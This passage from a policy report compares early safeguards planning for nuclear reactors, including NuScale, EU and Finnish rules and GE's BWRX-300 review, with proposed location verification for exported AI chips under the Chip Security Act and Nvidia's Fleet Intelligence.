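The team then sketched a safeguards arrangement. It would put a seal on the shielding above each module, because staff must remove that shielding before moving the module. It would use four camera units, one on the machine that moves the fuel, where it could record serial numbers. Other instruments would show when someone opened a gate between pools, ran the crane or moved radioactive fuel out of the storage pool. Inspectors would also visit at short notice.

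Coles and colleagues checked this arrangement against five ways of diverting fuel. They judged that it would probably detect each one in time and that the design created no new kind of diversion, but said a more detailed analysis might lead to a different conclusion. The lower layer of spent fuel remained the weak point because inspectors might not notice dummy assemblies there until the operator moved the fuel out. The arrangement therefore depends on the cameras over the pool.

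NuScale's designers instead asked for functional requirements that would keep the plant easy to inspect as technology changed. The laboratory team therefore extended the method and wrote guidelines for what the building must provide, without naming particular instruments. Like Bjornard and colleagues' minimum list, such guidelines partly address industry's complaint about unfinished requirements, but the vendor still has no guarantee that the agency will find the provision sufficient.

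The analysis, including the extra guidelines, took less than a month and used only non-proprietary information. Coles and colleagues conclude that small-reactor designers would probably accept this amount of effort. The trial does not really test that, because the laboratory's own safeguards specialists answered the questions. Coles and colleagues admit that an analyst who knew the IAEA's guidance would probably have found many of the difficulties without the questionnaire. An engineer new to the subject would need training first. The month also presumably excludes delays in coordinating with NuScale.

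The study is good evidence that specialists can find the main safeguards problems of a fairly conventional reactor early and without access to its secrets. Because the company took no position on the guidelines or the conclusions, the study is weak evidence of what vendors would do by themselves. Coles and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well at an early stage for more radical designs. The owners of those designs probably have the most secrets to protect.

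One of their recommendations shows that secrecy can also limit what vendors learn. The team suggests that designers leave the analysis of diversion routes to the IAEA. To do it well, engineers would need training in the weaknesses of safeguards measures and the ways a state might misuse a plant. The team doubts that such training could be both effective and widely accessible.

### Complaints, conditions and refusals

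STUK and FANC, Hebditch and colleagues, and Bjornard and colleagues all describe reluctance, but none of them names a company that refused to share a design with the IAEA. The lack of named cases does not prove that refusals are rare, because a vendor that decides not to contact the IAEA leaves no record, and an official who hears a refusal under a non-disclosure agreement cannot publish it.

In their own statements, the companies mostly set conditions or complain. The four suppliers in 2009 wanted the process to stay voluntary, and NuScale wanted lasting requirements. Levy objects that nobody tells Westinghouse early enough what to build. Her colleague Bredenkamp, who warned in the IAEA article that retrofitting gets costly, is the lead author, with Caretti and colleagues, of the full paper on the same subject, *Reactor Designer Lessons learned on the Approach to Safeguards by Design*. At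 least at this company, the same people support early planning and are frustrated with the requirements.

Some companies did discuss safeguards early. STUK and FANC report that Fennovoima, which was then planning a nuclear power plant in Finland, negotiated regularly with its Russian supplier to include safeguards in the design and told STUK about its progress. A vendor may find it easier to accept such a request from a customer than from an inspectorate.

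Third Way, an American think tank that works with vendors, held a meeting alongside the IAEA's first international conference on small modular reactors. *Preparing Advanced Nuclear for Global Deployment*, its summary of the meeting, argues that contact between governments is no longer enough for such a varied group of vendors and that the IAEA and its members should involve private companies more. The summary also lists the balance between costs and safeguards requirements among its main points. These are an advocate's conclusions from a discussion, so they cannot show how many vendors object or what they object to.

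*Industry Views on Security of SMRs* reports a survey about protecting small reactors against attack, and proposes expanding it and adding interviews. The same method would suit the question of what vendors are willing to show the IAEA, and when, if companies could answer anonymously.

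## Why adoption stayed largely voluntary, and where law requires early action

The four companies that commented on the American framework in 2009 offered to cooperate only if it stayed voluntary. It did, mainly because no international body had the power to make it compulsory.

### Where the legal duty stops

Under a safeguards agreement, a state promises to describe its plants, and it alone answers to the IAEA if the description comes late. The agency cannot license or fine a vendor, or order it to move a camera mount.

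Even the state's duty can begin late in the engineering work. STUK and FANC explain that a supplementary arrangement sets the final date for design information, which can be only weeks or months before the plant starts up. A state that reports as soon as it decides to build may still be describing a standard design that the vendor has largely finished.

IAEA staff therefore rely on persuasion. Poirier and colleagues recommend safeguards-by-design as a way to reduce risks to a project's scope, schedule, budget and licensing, and they stress that it introduces no new requirements. This is accurate and reassures companies that fear extra rules, but it also means nobody has grounds to complain when a vendor ignores the advice.

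### Arguments over a voluntary scheme

Sovereignty is the hardest obstacle to a compulsory scheme. States accepted inspection on negotiated terms, which limit the IAEA to the minimum information it needs. To put a duty on vendors, states would have to negotiate a new agreement, or each exporting state would have to pass laws about plants its companies may build abroad. A vendor could avoid a strict national law by doing its early design work elsewhere.

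Companies' goodwill plausibly matters too, because the IAEA benefits more from an open conversation than from a completed form. A willing vendor can send a rough sketch and ask what is wrong with it, while a vendor acting under compulsion may send only what its lawyers think the rule requires. Nobody has compared voluntary and compulsory disclosure to check this.

Reactor designs also vary too much for one rule about equipment. The Global Nexus Initiative, a policy group, studied three types of advanced reactor and concluded that inspectors could safeguard many of the concepts, but that questions remained about how and at what cost (summarised in Duguay, 2020, *Small Modular Reactors and Advanced Reactor Security*). Legislators would struggle to specify camera positions for a reactor with liquid fuel before inspectors have a method for checking it.

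The main criticism of a voluntary scheme is that it reaches only willing companies. STUK and FANC write that companies otherwise have too little motivation and no obligation to bring safeguards into planning and design. Those that volunteer probably have safeguards staff, or customers in countries where the IAEA inspects every plant. A new company with an unusual reactor has more to gain from early advice but may not know whom to ask. Because the volunteers are probably more careful companies that would have had fewer problems anyway, their projects are also weaker evidence that early safeguards work helps.

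The variety of designs is a good argument against prescribing what to build, but a weak one against a reporting deadline, since any operator can describe its plant by a certain date, whatever the reactor type. Goodwill also matters less if the duty falls on the operator, which has to report eventually anyway. Whether a deadline achieves much is still disputed. If operators report late because they know little about safeguards, as STUK and FANC believe, an early deadline should help a great deal. But if they have decided that early contact is not worth the trouble, they can submit a few pages on time and change nothing in the design.

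### Rules that set a date

| Place | Rule | When the first design information is due | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, until July 2025 | Euratom Regulation 302/2005 | 200 days before construction starts | Operator |
| EU, since July 2025 | Euratom Regulation 2025/974 | When the main design options are defined, and no later than the first application for a construction licence | Operator, including a company still planning a plant |
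| Finland | 2008 law and 2011 STUK regulations, alongside the EU rules | Within 60 days of parliament's decision on the project taking effect | Operator |
| Belgium | Non-binding recommendations, alongside the EU rules | No fixed date beyond the EU's | Operator |
| United Kingdom | 2019 safeguards regulations | As soon as someone decides to build | Operator |
| United States | 2008 policy statement by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No date, but during design | Designers, without obligation |

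The gap is narrower in the European Union because the European Commission can regulate operators directly under the Euratom treaty. Under Regulation 302/2005, operators of major plants had to send preliminary design information at least 200 days before construction and complete information at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrived. STUK and FANC found that this generally left time to set up the accounting system. But by the time operators sent the information, designers had settled most of the layout, and construction had sometimes begun.

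*Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (European Commission, 2025) replaced the old rules, a change the Commission had proposed in December 2023 (Council of the European Union, 2024). The Commission's announcement listed safeguards-by-design provisions for certain complex plants among the main changes (European Commission, 2025). The regulation has applied since 6 July 2025, but the new design questionnaires took effect only on 16 December 2025, according to *Accession to the European Union treaty*, a list of rules kept by the Lithuanian regulator, VATESI.

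Under the new regulation, an operator planning a plant above a small size threshold must send a preliminary declaration as soon as it has defined the main design options, and no later than its first application for a construction licence. The Commission's inspectors then have six months to send their first observations or ask for more information. If the same six months had applied under the old regulation, an operator that reported on the last permitted day could have received the observations less than three weeks before construction started. The operator must still send a complete declaration 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives.

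The regulation defines an operator as anyone planning, building or running a plant. A start-up that intends to run its own demonstration reactor therefore has duties from the planning stage, while a vendor that only sells reactors has none. For a standard reactor, the vendor may have fixed the main design options years before an operator chooses it. In that case, even the earliest declaration the law allows comes after those choices are made.

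The early declaration also requires little. The operator must provide whatever it has on matters such as the owner, location, purpose, type and capacity. It "may" add the expected quantities of nuclear material and drawings of how the material will move and where it will be stored. Those drawings would help an inspector most in choosing a camera position, but a cautious operator can leave them out until the complete declaration is due.

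Early reporting does not guarantee an early decision. The Commission sets out each plant's measurement points, cameras and seals in a separate decision, which it should try to adopt before the plant starts operating. It acknowledges that its feedback often depends on third parties. An operator may therefore report during design but learn the final requirements only near start-up, a problem vendors already have with the IAEA.

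Operators also receive no payment under the regulation for acting early. The European Commission reimburses only special services, and only under an agreement signed beforehand. An operator that reserves floor space and cable routes on its own initiative bears the cost, as it does under the IAEA's finance clause. The Commission described its revisions as limited in scope and targeted at lessons from an evaluation of the old regulation.

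Finland requires design information earlier. Before a company can apply to build a nuclear plant there, the government must decide in principle that the project serves the good of society, and parliament must ratify the decision. Since 2011, STUK's regulations have required the operator to submit preliminary design information within 60 days of ratification. Finland had first changed its nuclear law in 2008 to take account of experience at Olkiluoto 3.

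So soon after a political decision, the operator may not have chosen a vendor, and its first submission may contain little that an engineer could use. But the Finnish rules also aim to get safeguards into the bid specification. An operator that has to talk to STUK before it seeks bids can learn what to ask vendors for.

Belgium relies on recommendations for everything beyond the EU rules. One example was FANC's note to the operator of the spent fuel stores at Doel and Tihange. STUK and FANC report that the parties took the same approach from the pre-licensing phase of RECUMO, a project to recycle uranium residues, where the processes make safeguards far more challenging. The parties plan to do so again for MYRRHA, a research reactor. These recommendations have no legal force, but operators have a strong reason to comply because they need the regulator's approval for the rest of their project.

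The American approach is weaker. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2008 policy statement on advanced reactors listed international safeguards among the matters for designers to consider, along with security, emergency planning and theft. Hebditch and colleagues wrote in 2010 that designers might still avoid the upfront cost because the IAEA was unlikely to select their plants. They also noted that the regulator had not explored or adopted a safeguards-by-design process, although its flexible approach to licensing would let an applicant use one. In 2024 the regulator proposed Part 53, a separate licensing framework for advanced reactors. The 2010 review predates Part 53, so it does not cover whether the framework goes further on IAEA safeguards.

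### Reviews before a licence application

Some regulators review a standard design before any operator has applied to build it. Unlike the rules on operators, these reviews involve the vendor directly. The vendor takes part because it wants the regulator's opinion, and the regulator can then ask for a safeguards submission along with the safety case.

In Britain this review is called the Generic Design Assessment. The Environment Agency, one of the regulators involved, explains that early assessment should avoid costly changes after construction has begun. Advocates make the same argument for safeguards-by-design, while the assessment applies it to every regulatory concern at once. ONR's *Step 2 Assessment of Safeguards* (2025), a report on a reactor designed by GE, explains that the 2019 safeguards regulations apply to the operator. However, ONR expects the vendor to provide generic design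 information during the assessment and to be willing to discuss safeguards with the IAEA if the agency selects the reactor.

ONR admits that its written guidance is out of date. The main guide for vendors contains few references to safeguards, and a more detailed one from 2019 still needs updating for the national system that replaced Euratom's in January 2021. A vendor that follows the guides closely could therefore underestimate what the safeguards inspector wants.

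Canada has a vendor design review for small reactors. Duguay, who works for the Canadian regulator, explains that it examines security-by-design proposals and how they connect with safety, safeguards and operations, though the account is mainly about theft and sabotage. The regulator also recognises a need to give designers sensitive information about the threats their plants must withstand. The review lets the regulator raise IAEA requirements early, but Duguay's account does not show how often vendors change a design as a result.

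### What GE's safeguards chapter commits it to

GE's submission for the BWRX-300, a boiling water reactor of about 300 megawatts, shows what a vendor promises in such a review. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy, now GE Vernova Hitachi, applied to enter the British assessment in December 2022, and the regulators worked on the design from January 2024 to December 2025.

GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy's *BWRX-300 UK Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Chapter 28* (2025) covers safeguards. It explains the treaties and British regulations, lists the design information ONR will want, and calls safeguards-by-design a voluntary best practice. It also describes review points in GE's design process where staff check the safeguards documents. For the preliminary design phase, it states that the design will incorporate any equipment ONR needs for safeguards.

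The notice at the front of the chapter limits how far that last statement commits GE. GE's only commitments about the information are those in its contracts with customers and participating utilities, and nothing in the chapter changes those contracts. A future British operator that wanted the equipment would need to specify it in its own contract.

A table of future actions also assigns most of them to the "future licensee". GE takes on three during the assessment: two declarations under Britain's additional protocol with the IAEA, which extends reporting to matters such as research and future plans, and a first description of the plant. The future licensee is responsible for the other 16, including every design declaration that British law requires, the accounting plan and later reports. GE has not yet given these 16 entries tracking numbers.

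This division is legally correct, since the operator will hold the nuclear material and must account for it, and ONR agreed with it. But the operator's first legal declaration is due when someone decides to build. By then, GE will have made many of the layout choices that the declaration describes. The chapter includes no action for GE to reserve space or power for instruments after the assessment ends.

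The plant description that accompanied the chapter is more concrete. GE used the IAEA's questionnaire format, which ONR accepted in place of the British form, so the company could reuse much of the work elsewhere. It mapped the routes fuel would take and proposed a material balance area with measurement points. It stated that the refuelling floor has provisions for video and radiation monitors to help inspectors follow fuel from receipt to storage.

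ONR found no fundamental safeguards shortfall that could prevent it from allowing construction, though it will need more detail on accounting systems as the design matures. Its inspector mostly judged whether GE understood the requirements and had supplied enough information for an early design. That test is reasonable at this stage, but passing it does not mean anyone has checked a camera's view against a finished layout. The inspector also noted that GE had designed the reactor mainly to American expectations.

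Safeguards comments had little chance of changing the design during the assessment. GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy planned to complete the assessment without changing the reference design, and to deal with later changes when a site project applies for a licence. It has no plans for the third and final step, in which it could have sought formal acceptance of the design. According to the ONR summary report, GE expects any further review by the British regulators to involve a particular site and a future licensee. The design was at an advanced concept stage, so changes are still possible, but the next formal occasion to request them depends on a British customer.

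ONR reports that GE has given the IAEA early design information for its project in Canada. IAEA safeguards are compulsory in Canada, whereas in Britain, a nuclear-weapon state, the agency may never select the plant for inspection. This example suggests that vendors share designs earlier where they expect inspection, although GE may also have done so because its customer or the Canadian authorities asked.

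### Contracts, export licences and buyers

The notice in GE's chapter shows why the bid specification matters legally as well as financially. No safeguards rule in the table above binds a company that only sells reactors, but a contract can. STUK and FANC recommend including safeguards in the specifications for modifications and decommissioning too, where operators can easily forget them.

A contract still protects a buyer only if the buyer knows what to ask for. Finland's early deadline helps because it brings operators into contact with STUK before they buy. A state without an experienced authority might need the IAEA or another country's regulator to help write the specification.

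Governments could use export conditions to influence their own vendors. Nuclear cooperation agreements already attach obligations to traded nuclear material, and the EU regulation requires operators to report which material carries them. Those obligations follow the material, so they don't affect design choices such as where to put a cable route. An exporting state could refuse an export licence until the vendor had discussed its design with the IAEA, but none of the rules in the table does this.

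Such a condition would give the vendor's home state leverage over a company that the buyer's regulator cannot reach. But if only one country imposed it, its vendors would face a delay that foreign competitors avoided. And if it applied only when the vendor sought the licence, the design might already be fixed. Requiring early contact in return for public research funding would take effect sooner, but only for companies that accept the money.

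Buyers can exert the same pressure without any new law. ONR reports that GE saw a benefit in building an early relationship with the IAEA in case customers in non-nuclear-weapon states wanted the reactor. STUK and FANC tell vendors that experience with safeguards can be a competitive advantage, but neither cites a contract that a vendor won for this reason.

### Evidence that rules changed what vendors did

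Finland comes closest to offering a comparison before and after a rule. Work on Olkiluoto 3 began before the 2008 law, and its safeguards equipment caused trouble. Fennovoima planned its reactor under the later rules and held regular talks with its Russian supplier before it had a construction licence, which is at least consistent with the rule having worked.

The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the two projects had different operators and vendors, and Finnish officials had learned from Olkiluoto 3 regardless of any change in the law. Fennovoima also cancelled its contract with the supplier in May 2022, so nobody will find out whether the planned equipment would have fitted.

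Belgian operators discussed safeguards before or during early design without a binding national rule, much as Fennovoima did in Finland with one, which complicates the case for compulsion. In both cases, the regulator raised the subject early and kept asking about it. That may matter more than whether the request is legally binding, at least in countries with few operators and a well-staffed authority. A regulator with less time or expertise would probably gain more from a fixed deadline, which applies even if no official remembers to ask.

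For the British assessment, GE wrote a safeguards chapter, described the plant in the IAEA's format and filed a declaration of its ten-year plans. But ONR does not identify any feature of the reactor that GE added or moved because of the safeguards review. The provisions for monitors on the refuelling floor may have come from the review, from earlier reactors or from the Canadian project.

No one has published a measurement of how many vendors changed a design because of these rules, or how much earlier they did so. The new EU regulation could provide the data for one. Operators will submit their declarations electronically and must report significant design changes, so the Commission could compare when each operator first reported with the number and timing of the safeguards changes that followed. The regulation calls for an evaluation by July 2035, within ten years of its entry into force.

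## Chipmakers and built-in location checks

None of the nuclear rules binds a company that only sells reactors, but American lawmakers are considering a duty on sellers of AI chips. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the restrictions. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to include a way to check that chips stay where the government has allowed them to go.

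The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that train and run large AI models, and the American company Nvidia is the leading maker. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a 2025 article from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes the usual smuggling route. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China within three months.

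### How a timed reply shows where a chip is

Location verification means checking that an exported AI chip is where its seller or buyer says it is. An auditor can visit a data centre and count the chips. The technical method that has attracted the most interest is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message.

Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explained the method to Transformer. Trusted "landmark servers" stand at known places. One of them sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a cryptographic key that proves its identity, a process called attestation. The server measures the delay. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

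*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

where *d* is the distance, *c* the speed of light (about 300 kilometres per millisecond) and *t* the time between sending the message and receiving the reply. The division by two allows for the journey out and back.

Suppose a buyer has declared that its chips are in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in nearby Singapore receives a reply from one of them after 5 milliseconds. That chip is at most 750 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen, where the New York Times found vendors openly selling restricted Nvidia chips, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through optical fibre, which carries light at roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

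A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little because the network may be congested. A disconnected chip sends no reply. The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip. If someone copied the key to a computer in Malaysia, that computer could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Satellite positioning is a poor alternative because its signals are too weak to penetrate a data centre and are easy to fake.

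Unlike a kill switch, a location check would not let someone disable a chip remotely. Transformer notes that neither the timing method nor the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch or a backdoor (a hidden way into the chip). Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) also says the bill would let officials find diverted chips but not turn them off.

The distinction between a location check and a kill switch may not last. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that he will propose a stricter one next year, according to Infobae. It would require operators to hold a licence to run advanced processors, and each processor to verify its licence before connecting. Withholding the licence could then have much the same effect as a kill switch. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to fear that a location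 check is a first step toward one, although Congress would have to pass the second bill separately.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Four Republicans and four Democrats introduced the U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced a Senate version. Under the bill's three main provisions, the Commerce Department would require location verification before export, companies would report tampering or diversion, and the department would study further security features, according to AGORA's *H.R. 3447 Chip Security Act* (2025), a machine-generated summary that no editor had checked. Transformer reports that the deadline for adding the checks is 180 days after the bill becomes law.

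Some critics called that unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture typically take two or three years. IAPS estimated that a software rollout could take as little as six months. The dispute was therefore largely about whether the checks needed new hardware.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 is looser. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year, the Commerce Department must require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The mechanism may be software, firmware (low-level software stored on a device), hardware or a physical measure, and Commerce chooses which kinds count. It must make it possible to reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with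 techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Because of the one-year limit and the feasibility condition, the mechanism is likely to be software for existing chips rather than new hardware.

Commerce could also accept a much weaker method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals among the permitted methods. An attestation here is a company's written declaration, which a shell company set up for smuggling would presumably sign.

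Rehman, who has no legal background, objects to the bill's "periodic" audits because an owner who knew the date could return missing chips or remove incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Rehman would prefer random or short-notice visits, as in nuclear inspection. The safeguards arrangement sketched for NuScale's reactor also relied on short-notice visits.

A later amendment text, dated 28 June (House Rules Committee, 2026), would have Commerce consult experts in areas such as hardware security, privacy and export compliance, and report to Congress within 210 days of the bill becoming law. This would partly provide the feasibility review that trade groups had asked for a year earlier.

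The bill was not law at the start of December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The vote was 42 to 0 according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a copy of the congressional record, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

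Supporters have since tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

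Accounts differ on whether the Senate text already included the Chip Security Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that it did, while Newsroom America, two days later, describes the act as under consideration for inclusion. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still circulating revised wording in November.

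In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety advocacy group and supports such measures, gives up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures will pass. His estimate is not specific to the location-check bill. A new Congress starts on 3 January 2027, so if the final defence act leaves out the location checks, their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

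### Who wants location checks

The Republican speaker of the House and the Democrat due to succeed him both favour putting chip restrictions in the defence act, according to Lau and colleagues. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the government to explore location verification, but by November 2026 the administration had not endorsed the export bills. FDD Action, an advocacy group, endorses the Chip Security Act in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), arguing that China has repeatedly obtained advanced American chips through smuggling and that the bill would make export controls more effective.

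Three technology companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, also wrote to congressional leaders in support of a bill to prevent AI chips from being smuggled to China and other countries. They argued that better verification would bring chipmakers faster export approvals, access to new markets and larger contracts, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of an NBC report. The companies acknowledged that they would also benefit, because they develop location-tracking technology.

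Reactor vendors have similarly been told that safeguards experience helps win orders. The organisations that told them this wanted early planning to spread, but were not hoping to sell the equipment. The chip companies' forecast may still prove right, since an export official would probably find it easier to approve a sale that somebody can check. No published figure shows how much faster approvals would become or how many sales would follow.

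### Nvidia's objections and the answers to them

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, joined the trade group TechNet and others in a letter opposing what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a review of technical feasibility and common standards before any legislation. In March 2026, the association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

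Nvidia's own objections concern security and trust. In 2025, Chinese authorities raised questions about the security of its chips, and Transformer thinks the tracking bill had fuelled their concerns. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors, and argued that both were bad ideas. The security argument is that anyone, including hackers, who discovers a built-in way to control a chip can use it. The commercial worry is that foreign customers who distrust American chips may buy from a competitor such as China's Huawei.

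Supporters answer that the bill requires neither feature. A timed reply shows roughly how far away a chip is, without revealing its exact position or the data it is processing. This argument addresses the fear of a kill switch well. It is weaker against broader security concerns, because any software that answers outside messages gives attackers something more to examine. How serious this risk is depends on how well engineers write and test the software.

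The answer is weakest on trust, because a customer may not care about the difference between a tracker and a backdoor. China raised its concerns before any law required a location check, which suggests the proposal alone can cause suspicion. But China is the country the export controls are meant to restrict, so its reaction is poor evidence of how a buyer in Malaysia or Europe would react.

Transformer adds that Huawei's chips were still far behind American ones in quality and scale, which limits how many customers could leave. The bill's sponsors want to keep those customers too. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) opens by stating that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI systems.

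The industry's claim that tracking might be infeasible has become harder to defend. Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that of course they could track chips, according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account, so the claim rests on his word. The requirements Nvidia has since placed on its own customers are stronger evidence that tracking is feasible.

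### What Nvidia has built

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets data-centre operators monitor their GPUs. Nvidia's blog described it as opt-in. According to Converge Digest, the software is free, cannot change the settings of the machines it runs on, and has code that anyone can inspect. Infobae reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

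In early October 2026, Nvidia still would not answer MIT Technology Review's questions about built-in location checks. It instead sent a statement calling the known diversion of American chips insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had.

Nvidia changed its position that November, when its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation in the United States for suspected smuggling, became a political scandal. On 30 November, it began requiring "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out computing power) outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software judges location partly from communication delays, much as the landmark method does. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) says the results will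 support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’* (2026) reports. In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.

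Nvidia's new requirement undermines the claim that location checks are untested and perhaps infeasible, but it falls well short of what the bill's supporters want. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. By comparison, Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers alone by May 2026, though none had shipped.

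Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar notes that it has not disclosed any penalties for customers that fail to comply. The requirement applies to known cloud companies, but smugglers often buy through firms that soon disappear. Such a firm could run the software until it shipped the chips onward, then remove it. The chips would stop reporting, and Nvidia could not tell from the software where they had gone.

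### What the check would cost

No one has published an estimate of what a location check would cost per chip, or of the full engineering cost to chipmakers, though figures exist for some parts of these costs.

| Item | Published estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Possibly under $1 million | Transformer, citing IAPS researchers |
| 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each | $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year | Transformer, citing IAPS researchers |
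| Extra Commerce Department staff | $12 million over 2026–2031 | Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) |
| Chipmakers' full engineering and support costs | None | – |

The first two figures come from researchers who study location verification, and no chipmaker has confirmed them. Servers might cost less, because a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used ordinary Google cloud servers instead of new ones. In September 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded that signals from the chip would be the cheapest of the bill's options, according to Infobae's account of the MIT Technology Review article.

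If the system covered a million exported chips for five years, the firmware and servers would cost roughly $13.5 million to $63.5 million, or about $14 to $64 per chip. With only 100,000 chips, the cost per chip would rise to between $135 and $635, still little for a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. These estimates leave out customer support, investigations of false alarms and the work of keeping the software secure.

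They also leave out lost sales, which could matter far more. Suppose a chipmaker exports $20 billion in chips a year. Losing 1% of those sales because customers dislike the checks would cost it $200 million in annual revenue, 16 times the highest estimate for the servers. Lost sales are the industry's strongest argument on cost, but nobody has published a measurement of them.

The official estimate covers little of the cost to chipmakers. The Congressional Budget Office assumes that the Commerce Department would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each. It does not count the security mechanisms as a federal mandate on exporters, because companies already need a licence to export these chips and have no presumption of getting one. The only mandate it counts is a duty on some companies without licences to provide information on request, which it expects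 to cost less than $214 million a year.

Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen (2026) say in *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* that the bill could bring Nvidia new compliance costs and reporting duties, but they give no figure for the costs.

### Where chipmakers resemble reactor vendors

A reactor vendor that leaves out a camera mount often saves its own money at the operator's expense. Chipmakers face a similar split, since they pay for the engineering while the public benefits from keeping chips from a military rival. Their incentive is in one respect worse, because a smuggled chip has already been sold and earns its maker as much as any other. Nvidia still has reasons to care about smuggling, including its reputation and its need for export licences, and Huang told senators that the company had never knowingly diverted chips.

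Secrecy causes problems in both the nuclear and chip industries. Reactor vendors want to protect their unlicensed designs from inspectors, while the sensitive information about chips belongs mostly to customers, who may not want a supplier or a foreign government to know where their machines are or what they are doing. A timing check reveals less than an inspector's walk through a reactor hall, and open code lets customers see what the software collects. But Fleet Intelligence also gathers data on power, temperature and networking, so customers who want its location check have to share that data too.

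Both industries also complain about unfinished requirements. Reactor vendors want the IAEA to settle its safeguards approach before they freeze a design. Chipmakers asked for a feasibility review and common standards first, and the March text would let Commerce take up to a year to choose a mechanism. A company that began work immediately might build a system for timed replies and then find that Commerce preferred audits.

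The rule that late additions cost more than early ones is only partly true of chips. If the check needs a new part on the chip, a company that missed one design cycle might wait two or three years for the next. But James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, says Nvidia's documentation shows that the necessary key is already inside its processors. If so, software may be enough. Fleet Intelligence currently offers attestation only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, not on the older Hopper chips that it also monitors. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so the demonstration suggests that the older hardware can support a check even though the product does not.

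### Where the comparison breaks down

The cost formula for camera mounts gives a different answer for software. Providing for the mounts early made financial sense because a later retrofit, and the delay it caused, would cost far more. But if a firmware update costs $1 million whether the company writes it now or in three years, and delays nothing, acting early can't cost less than waiting, even if a law requiring the update is certain. Discounting makes waiting cheaper. A chipmaker therefore has no financial reason to act before a government or a customer insists, unless it expects faster licences in return.

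If chipmakers delay building in location checks, the public bears the harm. Engineers can later send an update to chips in a customer's data centre, but a smuggler who controls the machine can refuse to install it. Chips that disappear before the update will probably never receive it. Nuclear retrofits have less of this problem because the reactor is still there when inspectors ask to install a camera.

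The structure of the market also makes chip checks easier to introduce. Safeguards arrangements vary by reactor and country, but Nvidia can put the same software on every chip of a given generation, so one company's decision affects much of the market and spreads the cost over many units. Nvidia's market position also gives it great influence over what others believe is possible. When the industry association suggested that tracking might be infeasible, lawmakers had no comparable vendor to ask.

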